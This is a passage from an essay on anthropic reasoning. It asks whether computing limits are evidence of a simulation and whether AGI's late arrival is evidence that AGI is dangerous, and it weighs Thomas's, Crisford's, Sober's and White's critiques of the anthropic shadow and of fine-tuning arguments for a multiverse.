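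This explanation is weak because it fits almost any limit. Simulators would set the limit below what AGI needs if they wanted to save money, and above it if they wanted to watch AI arrive. If they also wanted to prevent simulations within simulations, they would set it between what AGI needs and what those simulations need.

Suppose, to be generous, that in a world nobody designed, the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 50 powers of ten. It then has a 2 per cent chance of landing in the tenfold band just above what AGI needs. Suppose also that simulators have a 10 per cent chance of aiming for that band and otherwise leave the limit to chance. The probability of finding it there in a simulation is 11.8 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 5.9. Finding the limit in that band would therefore raise the probability that we live in a simulation from 1 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

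However, the physical limits do not seem to lie in that band. Gwern collects estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At the higher figure, the planet-sized computer from Bostrom's estimate could run 10<sup>25</sup> brains at once. It could also simulate human history many times over, which simulators trying to save computing power would want to prevent. In this model, a limit outside the band gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which is slight evidence against simulation. A proponent could still point to practical obstacles, such as the slow and expensive improvement of chips, but we would also expect these in a world without simulators.

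Gwern adds that the further we push computing without disaster, the more confident we should be that nobody is simulating us. This inference works if a limit on computing would stop our chips from improving, because we would be here to notice. If simulators would instead enforce the limit by shutting the world down, nobody would be left to notice, which is the same selection effect as with a deadly AGI.

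### Expensive computing also means fewer simulations

Bostrom's argument needs computing to be cheap for the simulators. If f<sub>P</sub> is 0.1 and f<sub>I</sub> is 0.01, as before, the simulated share depends on N like this:

| Simulations per interested civilization (N) | Simulated share of people |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

If computing is severely limited in our world and the simulators' world is similar, few simulators would have enough computing power to simulate us, so N is small and we are probably not simulated. This would weaken the argument that the limits we observe reflect a simulator's limited computing power.

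Bostrom answers the general worry that simulated people cannot trust what they know about computers. If we live in a simulation, the third of his three options is true, and if we do not, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument goes ahead. This is a fair defence of the claim that one of the three options is true. It does not help someone who starts from tight limits on computing, because if we do not live in a simulation, those limits are real and N is no longer large.

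This problem goes away if the simulators' physics allows far more computing than ours, which Bostrom accepts is possible. But then we can't use what we know about computers to work out how many simulations they run. Gwern assumes that their physical laws resemble ours because this is simpler, and warns that radically different physics could invalidate any conclusion about the simulators.

Even with that assumption, Gwern finds that very little follows. Storing a megabyte for each of the roughly 10<sup>86</sup> particles in the observable universe would take 10<sup>92</sup> bytes. But the simulators might only need to cover the solar system, or the Earth, or a single mind, which might take 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. How much computing power they need also depends on how much inaccuracy they accept, which we don't know. Gwern notes that an early program that imitated Nintendo's NES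 games console ran on a 25-megahertz processor, while a much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz.

Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, raises a more basic objection, that the argument undermines itself. Our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the worlds they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a universe bigger than ours and is not our descendant. Aaronson grants that a low-resolution simulation would avoid the problem, but thinks this loses the simplicity that made the original argument attractive.

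How much weight we should give to simulators in an unfamiliar universe depends on how we read Bostrom's argument. On one reading, we start from the ordinary account of our world, add the simulations that our descendants will run, and realize that we can't tell which of these people we are. If you woke in a white room where a sign said that an experimenter had made nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, each in an identical room, you should be about 90 per cent sure that you were simulated. But if the sign said that the nine simulated people were squid, and you could see your hands, you would know that you were the unsimulated one.

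Our case is closer to the squid example. Future historians will not know exactly which books are on your shelf, so none of the people they simulate will see exactly what you see. If the ordinary account is true, the only person with your exact observations is not simulated, and this version of the argument fails.

On the other reading, pointing to your books may not be enough to escape the argument. For every story in which you are real and your descendants simulate people with different books, there is a similar story in which somebody else is real and simulates you, with your books. If the stories are about equally probable before we look at the evidence, we should take the ones in which you are simulated seriously. This version of the argument works better, but it relies on judgements about which stories are similar and how probable they are to begin with. An argument from tight computing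 limits needs a story in which the simulators' physics allows much more computing than ours. That story is less similar to the one in which you are real, so there is less reason to give it the same prior probability.

### What physics and computer science can settle

Some researchers have recently tried to settle the question on technical grounds. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) calculates the energy a simulation would need, using two physical limits. The first, from the study of black holes, is the most information a region of space can hold, which depends on its surface area. The second, from thermodynamics, is the least energy needed to erase one bit.

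Simulating the visible universe down to the smallest physical scale would take more energy than the visible universe contains. Simulating the Earth alone in the same detail would take about as much energy as tearing the Milky Way apart, and roughly that much again for every step of the simulation.

Vazza also considers a coarser simulation of Earth, with only enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos that cross the planet and reach a detector at the South Pole. Storing this version would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But Vazza thinks no one could get enough computing power to run it at a useful speed, even by using a black hole as the computer. Vazza concludes that only a universe with very different physical properties could simulate ours.

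The estimates are a good reason to reject a simulation that tracks the whole Earth's physics from inside a universe like ours. They do not exclude one that only makes the world look right to the people in it. Bostrom says Vazza misses the point for this reason, and he suggests elsewhere in the FAQ that simulators could alter the readings on scientific instruments. If so, they could add a neutrino to the detector's data without simulating the rock it passed through. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper. Their accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, also objects that Vazza leaves Bostrom's basic premise untouched.

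*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and calls the simulation hypothesis logically impossible. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so no computer could reproduce our universe. Aaronson had already answered this kind of argument when discussing similar ideas from Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff. Even if our physics cannot be computed, he argued, a larger universe whose physics is also uncomputable might simulate ours.

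Aaronson thinks we can make progress on how hard known physical theories are to simulate, and perhaps even on whether a computer could simulate the final theory. Discovering which parts of physics are computable would show what kind of machine could run our world, but not whether one does. An error message across the sky, by contrast, would be evidence of a simulation.

The results in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) are more abstract. Wolpert proves, from two assumptions that many physicists accept, that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that whole universe, including the computer. The first assumption is that a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, could calculate everything we can measure in the universe. The second is that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. The proof uses a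 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene which shows, roughly, that a program can work with a complete description of itself.

This contradicts the common claim that every simulated world must be computationally weaker than the one that runs it, which Aaronson's objection also relies on. It also makes it harder to assign a probability to the simulation hypothesis, because if we ran a perfect simulation of our own universe, we would be both the simulators and the simulated, and it is unclear how many copies of us to count. Wolpert also shows that no general procedure can decide which universes can simulate a given one.

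But Wolpert's proof allows memory to grow without limit, and the longer the simulation runs, the further it falls behind the universe it copies. Wolpert says the paper does not consider whether such a computer is possible under our laws of physics. Because the result sets aside speed, memory and cost, we can't use it to judge whether real limits on them are evidence of a simulator.

### AI that comes late and AI that is about to come

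Neither the energy estimates nor the theorems show how difficult it would be to build AI in a simulated world, and the timing argument predicts only that AI is about to arrive.

If simulators copy the approach to AGI once for each of the 100 worlds in the two-difficulty model, they will make 20 simulations in which AI is hard and 80 in which it is easy. Among both simulated and unsimulated people who live just before AGI, one in five will find that AI was hard, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An engineer in 1955 in a world where AI is easy could use the timing argument just as well as we can.

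The difficulty of building AI is evidence that we live in a simulation only if simulators prefer worlds where AI arrives slowly. They might, because a slow arrival gives people more choices that could change the outcome. If AI is hard to build in half of simulated worlds and 20 per cent of unsimulated ones, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a 1 per cent probability that we live in a simulation rises to about 2.5 per cent. But simulating eighty years of computers costs more than simulating five, so a simulator trying to save money would choose worlds where AI is easy to build, which would push the ratio below 1.

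If computing limits had put AGI permanently out of reach, nobody could study its arrival, and the timing argument would give us no reason to expect simulated people in our position. Simulators who wanted to use less computing power might find such a world ideal.

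## The case that our survival shows nothing about danger

The 5-to-1 result in favour of danger comes from comparing only people who are alive eighty years after the first computers. Critics of this kind of reasoning say that we should use all our evidence, including the fact that we are alive. If we do, the evidence for danger disappears.

### The two-difficulty model with one world

Suppose that ours is the only world. AI had a 20 per cent chance of being hard to build and an 80 per cent chance of being easy, and we start with even odds on danger and safety. There are four possible histories:

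| | AI is hard (20%) | AI is easy (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is dangerous** | At year eighty people are alive and see no AGI | At year eighty everyone is dead |
| **AGI is safe** | At year eighty people are alive and see no AGI | At year eighty people are alive and have AGI |

We can take in our evidence in two steps. We begin with the fact that we are alive at year eighty. This had a probability of 0.2 if AGI is dangerous and was certain if AGI is safe, so the odds on danger fall from even to 1 to 5, a probability of 17 per cent. Then we look around and see no AGI. Given that we are alive, this was certain if AGI is dangerous and had a probability of 0.2 if AGI is safe. The odds on danger rise by a factor of five and are even again:

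(0.2 / 1) × (1 / 0.2) = 1

The argument for danger uses the factor of five and leaves out the factor of one fifth.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the value 0.2. The table shows that we are alive and see no AGI exactly when AI is hard. An AGI that nobody has built cannot kill anyone, however deadly it would be. So our evidence has probability h on either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is h/h, or 1. The same is true if AGI kills everyone with some probability d. The chance that people are alive is then h + (1 − h)(1 − d), and the chance that they see no AGI, given that they are alive, is h divided by that sum. The product of these two chances is h, whatever d is.

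This assumes that AI is equally likely to be hard to build whether AGI is dangerous or safe. Suppose instead that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, which would make AI easy to build and might also let an AI improve itself too fast for anyone to control. AI might then have a 10 per cent chance of being hard to build if AGI is dangerous and a 30 per cent chance if it is safe. If we began with even odds, finding that AI is hard to build would lower the probability of danger from 50 to 25 per cent. Someone who thinks that complicated machines are harder to control could choose numbers that raise the probability instead. Either update would rest on ordinary evidence about engineering, so an alien watching us through a telescope should make it too.

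Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give a general method for treating your own existence as evidence, which they use mainly to study life on other planets. They imagine a program that simulates a universe, then reports the details of one being picked at random, or reports that there were none. The probability of your evidence is the probability that the program would report exactly your details.

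In the two-difficulty model, suppose that as many people live before AGI could first have been built as between then and year eighty, and that we count no one who lives later. The program can pick someone from the second group who sees no AGI only if AI is hard, which is the case in a fifth of runs. In those runs, it picks from the second group half the time. This outcome therefore occurs in one run in ten whether AGI is dangerous or safe, so the ratio is again 1.

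### Thomas's supervolcano

The most detailed attack on the anthropic shadow is about natural disasters. Ćirković and colleagues claim that we underestimate how often potentially fatal disasters happen, because we could not have found a fatal one in our past. Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks".

Thomas imagines that a supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and that life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q but not P, and he can tell from the geological record what fraction of generations were preceded by an eruption. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to that fraction, just as someone who has tossed a coin many times should be confident that its chance of heads is close to the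 observed frequency.

The argument for this starts with the coin and changes one thing at a time:

1. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times and counts the heads. He should estimate the bias from the count.
2. Now Jacob has a dog that sometimes barks at heads, with a known probability. The dog never barks. Given the number of heads, the chance of this silence is the same whatever the coin's bias, so Jacob should not change his estimate.
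3. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth. She finds some eruptions and no fatal ones. An eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so she should estimate P from the record.
4. Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack, while she knows that she is Jill. Whatever P is, somebody with their shared evidence is equally likely to be either of them, so Jack should agree with Jill.

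Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption. Thomas thinks this difference doesn't matter, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on what other evidence we could have had.

The step from the dog to Mars is the most open to dispute, because a fatal eruption changes how many people exist and a barking dog doesn't. Suppose Jill forgot who and where she was, and knew only that she was somebody. Learning that she is Jill would then favour histories with fewer people, so it could change her opinion about eruptions. Thomas answers that we should match our beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and that this rule shouldn't depend on what we would think in a situation as strange as Jill's. Thomas expects this to be controversial, and a strict follower of the self-sampling assumption could reject it.

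### Where the factor of 5.5 goes

In the example from Ćirković and colleagues, the probability of an eruption (P) is 1/2 and the probability of surviving one (Q) is 1/10, so the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the record. Thomas agrees that if P is 1/2, surviving histories will contain eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But he doesn't think it follows that people who find eruptions at that rate should believe that P is 1/2.

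We can check this with a short record. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods and is choosing between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11. The probability of surviving all eleven periods is about 0.14 per cent if P is 1/2 and 39 per cent if it is 1/11, so survival favours the lower value by a factor of about 280. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption favours the higher value by a factor of about 3.9. Together, the two facts favour the lower value by about 72 to 1, the same ratio Jack would get from the eruption record alone if eruptions could not kill anyone.

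Thomas calls it a form of base-rate neglect to use the record "given that we survived" without first asking what survival shows. The argument from hard AI makes the same mistake.

However, Jack already knows how deadly eruptions are, whereas we want to know how deadly AGI is. In the more general model of Ćirković and colleagues, a record without disasters is no evidence about how deadly they would be. Eighty years without AGI suggest only that early AGI was unlikely, and Jill on Mars would conclude the same.

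### When selection does mislead

Thomas accepts that selection can make evidence worthless. One example is a version of Eddington's net. In another, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart. David would have found ten living centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

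Small changes to these stories would give Sarah and David good evidence. If Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. If David had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. In both versions of each story, Sarah could not have caught a small fish and David could not have met a centenarian who had already died of a heart attack. So evidence is not worthless just because the observer could not have seen anything else.

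David's two methods correspond to the two answers in the two-difficulty model. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether AGI is dangerous. If the outsider searches for a world that still has people at year eighty, and finds that they have no AGI, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of danger. If the outsider picks a world before anyone there has built a computer, and at year eighty it has people and no AGI, the ratio is 1. Nobody picked our world by either method, so the dispute is partly about which method our situation resembles more.

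### Two earlier estimates of natural risk

Thomas's criticism also applies to two papers that try to correct for selection. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is

e<sup>−μt</sup>

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000, and probably lower than 1 in 87,000.

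Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask what would happen if a species needed a long time to become capable of studying its own past. In most versions of this model the effect is small, because if the extinction rate were high, the few species that became observers would have done so unusually quickly and would find only a short history behind them. The exception is a version in which becoming an observer takes a fixed time, τ. The likelihood is then e<sup>−μ(t − τ)</sup>. If τ is the whole 200,000 years, the likelihood equals 1 for every extinction rate μ, so survival would be no evidence about the rate. They find this version implausible because biology and culture always involve some chance.

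Thomas thinks the argument about plausibility is unnecessary. Even if it always takes 200,000 years to produce an observer, we learned this from biology and history, and it means our ancestors survived that long, which is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood is again e<sup>−μt</sup>, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on μ. Both papers therefore leave the original bounds roughly unchanged, but for different reasons.

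Thomas's view differs more from that of Tegmark and Bostrom (2005). In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they say that our planet's long survival gives "a false sense of security". In their view, a typical region of space could be sterilized every 10,000 years, and we could have survived this long through extreme luck.

They therefore base their own bound on the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e<sup>−t/τ</sup>, where τ is now the average time between catastrophes. If τ is small, a planet that formed as late as ours is unlikely. They rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

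Thomas objects that they take the existence of observers as given and never consider it as evidence. He uses the full 13.7 billion years that our region of space has survived and gets a lower limit of 4.5 billion years at the 95 per cent level. Counting survival as evidence therefore makes the universe look safer, but by less than a factor of two.

Neither number applies to AI, because Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because the same kinds of collisions also happen in nature.

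### A sky that turns green

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) reached the same conclusion two years before Thomas's paper, using a simpler example. Each catastrophe on a planet has a fixed chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green, which harms nobody. After a million years the sky is still blue. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, which is a reason for the inhabitants to raise their estimate of how often catastrophes happen. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly. The inhabitants can therefore ignore the sky and base their estimate on the number of past catastrophes. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock 2025) likewise argues that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to selection, not just to observers.

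A commenter, Jonas Moss, replied that the comparison fails because nobody can find themselves dead. For the planet to be a true parallel, it would need worms that cannot live under a green sky. Any living worm is then certain to see a blue sky, so seeing one cannot be evidence.

Crisford answered with an imagined game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If your survival is no evidence about which gun you hold, you should not mind switching guns for another round. But a player who switches has to fire the dangerous gun once, and so has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 2 for a player who keeps the same gun. Moss conceded that the worm's reasoning looked incoherent and withdrew the objection, but remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have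 observed our own non-existence.

A similar exchange took place under Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shares its title with Thomas's paper. Will Howard described a game in which each player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and dies on drawing a red ball. After many rounds, the surviving players can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. They have seen only green balls, so if they follow Bayes' rule they will choose another draw, even if a fifth of the balls in their jar are red. Howard first thought that they should distrust their evidence, but found by simulating the game that following Bayes' rule was the best strategy, because most of the players who get to choose have jars with few red balls.

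### The reply from many worlds

Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow can survive these objections only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and we compare ourselves just with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Crisford accepts the first assumption but calls the choice of observers arbitrary. "The same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after language did.

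The two-difficulty model uses both assumptions to get 5 to 1. Its date, eighty years after the first computers, is easier to define than Crisford's but no less arbitrary.

In an example by trammell, a commenter under Rose's post, there is one planet, and the risk of extinction after its first period is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent. Someone in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 per cent, under both SSA and SIA. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added a second planet, which raised the figure under SSA to 38.5 per cent. The probability stays at 50 per cent, the full shadow, only if there are many planets and the reference class contains only people in the second period. Finnveden called that class "wild", and both commenters agreed that Ćirković and colleagues do not argue for it.

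The writer Scott Alexander raised a better objection in the same thread. Most planets are too hot or too cold for life. We live on one that isn't, but we don't conclude that most planets are habitable, because we could not have found ourselves on the others. Ignoring selection would make us overestimate how common good conditions are, so it seems odd that it can't also make us underestimate how common disasters are. The user trammell replied that our survival is evidence about the Earth, not about other planets, and that the longer we last, the more reason we have to think the Earth is safe and not merely lucky.

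This reply works for volcanoes, since one planet can be quieter than another. It helps less with AI because, under the danger hypothesis, AGI kills its makers in every world that builds it, so we cannot conclude that AGI would be safe here without concluding that it is safe everywhere. If there are many worlds, somebody is alive at year eighty whether or not AGI is dangerous. The factor of one fifth therefore applies only if we take our evidence to be that people in this particular world are alive, which gives even odds. If our evidence is only that somebody is alive, the 5-to-1 result stands.

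### What would change the odds

Surviving a danger is different from never having faced it. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, considers a single world where the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chance of surviving was 90 per cent under the lower risk and 1 per cent under the higher. SSA and SIA agree about this. The people in the model cannot yet make the same calculation for AGI, because they have not built it.

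If people built an AGI and were still alive many years later, the danger hypothesis as defined here would be false. Supporters of the argument for danger would have to agree, because in their model, nobody survives in a world that has built a deadly AGI.

They might disagree about milder hypotheses, such as that AGI kills everyone half the time. Someone who starts with even odds between that hypothesis and the hypothesis that AGI is safe, and who uses all the evidence, would move to 2 to 1 odds that AGI is safe after surviving. Someone who considers only what survivors see might stay at even odds, because once every world has built AGI, all survivors are living after it on either hypothesis.

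The two views also differ on what more years without AGI would show. Suppose that only 10 per cent of worlds would still have no AGI a hundred years after their first computers, and that ours is one of them. If we count only survivors, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger rises from 5 to 10, so people should worry more about AGI the longer it fails to arrive. If we use all the evidence, the chance of being alive without AGI at year one hundred is 10 per cent whether AGI is dangerous or safe. The extra twenty years would show that AI is harder to build than we thought, but would not change the odds that AGI is dangerous.

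## Whether our own survival counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio in favour of danger is 5 if we take our survival for granted and 1 if we count it as evidence. Philosophers argued about this choice long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly while debating whether the universe's fitness for life is evidence for a designer or a multiverse. Their standard example is a failed execution.

### Fifty marksmen

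In the late 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie told a story in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. Leslie thought the prisoner would have every reason to suspect that they meant to miss. He considered it a poor answer to say that if they hadn't all missed, the prisoner wouldn't be there to wonder about it.

Suppose each marksman has a one in ten chance of missing by accident. The probability that all fifty miss by accident is then 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>, whereas they were certain to miss if they had planned to. If being alive counts as evidence, a prisoner who had thought the chance of a plot was only one in a billion should now put the odds at about 10<sup>41</sup> to 1 in favor of a plot.

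Elliott Sober argued in *The Design Argument* (2004) that the prisoner's survival gives a bystander, but not the prisoner, reason to suspect a plot. In his view, we have to allow for how we got our evidence, and the prisoner could only have got any by surviving. The prisoner should therefore ask how probable it is that they would find themselves alive, given that they are there to find anything. That probability is 1 whether or not there was a plot, as with Eddington's net.

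Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that this would forbid plainly correct inferences, and that Sober had treated the wrong information as background knowledge. The selection effect is only that *if* the prisoner sees anything after the shots, they will see that they are alive. The prisoner knew that beforehand, and it is true whether or not there was a plot. The selection effect does not include the further fact that the prisoner does see something, which is far more probable if there was a plot.

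In 2009, Sober conceded that the prisoner can treat their survival as evidence, but he still thought that we cannot treat our existence as evidence about the constants of physics. His reason was that the prisoner was alive before the shots and can ask how likely survival was at that time, whereas nobody was alive before the constants took their values.

A LessWrong post, *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, sides with the prisoner who shrugs and defends the reply that we could only have found a universe fit for life. It argues from the first-person point of view and rejects the whole notion of an observation selection effect, so its grounds differ from Sober's. Commenters offered other explanations for the fifty misses, including bad shooting and a God who deflected the bullets. Bad shooting is a serious possibility, because fifty marksmen who each miss nine shots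 in ten would all miss about once in 200 executions. That is rare, but vastly more likely than fifty experts all missing by accident. Survival supports every hypothesis that made it likely, and there may be several.

### A squad whose rifles jam

If building an AGI is the shot, nobody has fired at us yet. A closer parallel is a prisoner facing a firing squad. He knows that the armoury holds either live rounds or blanks, with even odds, and that damp makes every rifle jam on one morning in five. This morning, the rifles jam. Live rounds stand for dangerous AGI, blanks for safe AGI, and the damp for AI being hard to build.

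The argument for danger would count only the prisoners who survive. The rifles jammed for every survivor if the rounds are live, but for only one in five if they are blanks, so a jam favours live rounds by 5 to 1. But a guard who was never in danger sees the same jam and learns nothing about the ammunition, because damp is as likely with live rounds as with blanks. Like Thomas's Jack and Jill, the prisoner and the guard know the same facts and should presumably agree.

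On Sober's original view they don't, because the prisoner has to take being alive as given and the guard doesn't. On Weisberg's view and Sober's later one, the prisoner also counts being alive as evidence for blanks, which cancels the effect of the jam and leaves even odds.

Sober's later test is whether the observer was there before the danger, and it gives an awkward result for AI. A woman born in 1940 was alive before anyone could have built an AGI, so she is like the prisoner, but her grandson, born in 2000, is not. If we apply the test to individuals, she should stay at even odds and he should move to 5 to 1, even though they agree on every fact. The natural fix is to say that humanity was already there in 1945 and that everyone alive today can reason on its behalf. Both of them then get even odds. This fix doesn't work for the constants of physics, because humanity didn't exist before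 them.

The grandson might insist that his own existence is given, but then it matters exactly what he takes as given. In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2025) imagine a version of the principle that refers to Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge. Joe could not exist unless his parents had met, but it would be absurd to let their meeting restrict what we expect to see in a cosmological experiment. Azhar and Linnemann propose replacing the vague word "observers" with physical conditions that our theories can describe.

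With AI, the answer depends on what the grandson takes as given. Even a harmless early AGI would have altered millions of lives, and his parents would probably never have met. So if he takes as given that he exists, AI almost certainly had to be hard to build whether AGI is dangerous or safe, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He gets 5 to 1 only if he takes as given that someone is alive at this date. The idea that "I could not have observed my own absence" gives him no reason to choose that description.

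### The gambler and the double six

In 1987, Ian Hacking argued that a kind of reasoning he called the inverse gambler's fallacy is mistaken. A gambler, asked to bet on how many times the dice have already been rolled tonight, waits to see the next roll. It is a double six, and the gambler decides that there must have been many rolls before. But the probability of a double six on this roll is 1/36, however many rolls came before. The gambler's reasoning is similar to the thought that our survival needs no further explanation if there are many worlds, because somebody is bound to survive somewhere. According to Scientific American, Hacking was targeting the physicist John Wheeler's idea that our universe is the latest in a long series, and other philosophers later extended the charge to every inference from fine-tuning to a multiverse.

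Roger White gave the general version of this argument in 2000. We know that this universe permits life, and the existence of many universes doesn't make that more likely. It only makes it more likely that *some* universe permits life. White compares this to waking up sick and hearing someone suggest that Adam got drunk last night. If you knew only that somebody felt sick, that might be some evidence that Adam got drunk, but it isn't once you know that you are the sick person, because Adam's drinking doesn't make you more likely to feel sick.

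A common reply is that the gambler could have seen a bad roll but we could not have seen a lifeless universe. *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), by the philosopher Philip Goff, tests this with a woman called Jane. She exists only because her mother's IVF doctor rolled five dice, got five sixes, a 1 in 7,776 chance, and so fertilized the egg. Jane could not have observed any other result. She would still be wrong to conclude that many doctors have been rolling dice, since other doctors' rolls don't affect her own doctor's.

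Two urn examples show what the disagreement is about. *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument* (Friederich 2018) describes Darren Bradley's example, in which an urn holds either one or two balls. Each ball is equally likely to be small or large, and only a small one can fall through the hole. A small ball falls out. This had a probability of 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two, so it favours two balls by 1.5 to 1. Klaas Landsman answers with a row of urns, each holding a single ball. If you may look only at your own urn, a small ball there is no evidence about how long the row is. Bradley's example fits our situation if we could have found ourselves in whichever universe had life, while Landsman's fits if we could only have existed in this one.

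Friederich doubts that our ordinary standards of reasoning can decide between the two views. Even the Earth's fitness for life is compatible with both. Someone who had never heard of other planets might have inferred from this that there were many, and a critic could have objected that other planets would not help make this one habitable. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets, so the disagreement makes no practical difference. Both sides agree that explaining the Earth's habitability doesn't require a special law or a designer.

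### Is "this universe" a fair description?

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) give the most systematic defence of the multiverse in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. They agree with White that we must not replace specific evidence with weaker evidence. But they think nobody is entitled to assume that the specific evidence is equally probable however many universes there are.

They argue that the words "this universe" can mislead. Suppose there is either one universe, labelled One on the outside, or two, labelled One and Two, each with the same small chance of life. Someone inside a universe can't see its label and calls it Alpha. If there are two universes, Alpha might be either, and it is unclear which one Alpha would have been if neither had contained life. So although Universe One's chance of life does not depend on whether Two exists, it does not follow that the probability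 of "Alpha contains life" is independent of the number of universes.

Isaacs and colleagues then give an example in which there is either one universe or four, and the probability of one is 2/3. Each universe has a one in ten chance of containing a person and comes in one of four colours. You find yourself in a black one. SIA raises the odds on four universes by a factor of 4, and SSA raises them by a factor of about 3.4. A rule that uses only the fact that somebody sees black raises them by a factor of about 3.8. They prove that a wide range of other rules also favour the multiverse, given certain simplifying assumptions.

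The rule about "somebody" has strange results, though. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that there are 10<sup>100</sup> universes rather than one, and then you read a 410-page book of random letters. Somebody is nearly 10<sup>100</sup> times more likely to read that exact book if there are that many universes, so the rule implies that you should become almost certain that there are. Following the rule also means ignoring some good evidence. A coin toss decides whether one or two of three people will see a red light. You see red, which should favour "two" by 2 to 1. But somebody sees red in either case, so the rule leaves the odds unchanged.

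Another objection some philosophers raise against White is that a universe with different laws might not have been *this* universe at all, in which case it makes little sense to ask how likely this one was to have the right laws. Boyce discusses this objection in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*. It hardly affects the case of AI, because this would still have been the same world, with a different history, if a programmer in 1960 had stumbled on the right algorithm.

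The naming problem is also less serious for AI, because people could point to their world before anyone knew how hard AGI would be, whereas nobody could point to a universe before it had life. If people in 1945 had called their world "this one", the name would have kept its meaning even if everyone had died in 1960.

### Could hard AI be evidence of many worlds?

People can bring other worlds into the argument about AI in two ways, which are easy to confuse. They can infer that many worlds exist from the fact that AI was hard to build. Or they can already believe in many worlds, perhaps because of quantum mechanics, and use them to defend the 5-to-1 result.

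The inference to many worlds is weak even if White is wrong. With h = 0.2, there is a 20 per cent chance that a single world has people and no AGI at year eighty. With a hundred worlds whose difficulty varies independently, at least one almost certainly does. If we use only the fact that some such world exists, the likelihood ratio for a hundred worlds over one is almost 5, and adding worlds can never raise it above 5. A multiverse that started with a probability of one in a million would end with about five in a million. The fine-tuning of physics could give a far larger ratio because the chance that a single universe permits life may be tiny. On White's view, the ratio for hard AI is 1.

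Friederich (2019), in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*, suggests a different approach that takes life for granted from the start. If a single-universe theory correctly predicts the exact value of a constant, that usually favours it over a multiverse theory that allows many values. But if only values close to the real one permit life, living observers would find such a value in a multiverse too, and the single-universe theory loses much of its advantage. The AI version would compare a theory on which AGI is hard everywhere with one on which its difficulty varies between worlds. On the second theory, we have only a 20 per cent chance of finding AI hard, unless AGI is deadly, in which case everyone alive at our date finds it hard. So if AGI is deadly, finding AI hard would be equally likely on both theories and would favour neither.

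Boyce and Swenson conclude in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* (2024) that fine-tuning could even count against a multiverse. They assume that Hacking and White are right about chance, and give some weight to the possibility that a God, or some other purpose behind reality, favours life. If ours were the only universe, it would have to be fit for life to fulfil that purpose, but if there were many, another could fulfil it, so ours would be less likely to be fit for life.

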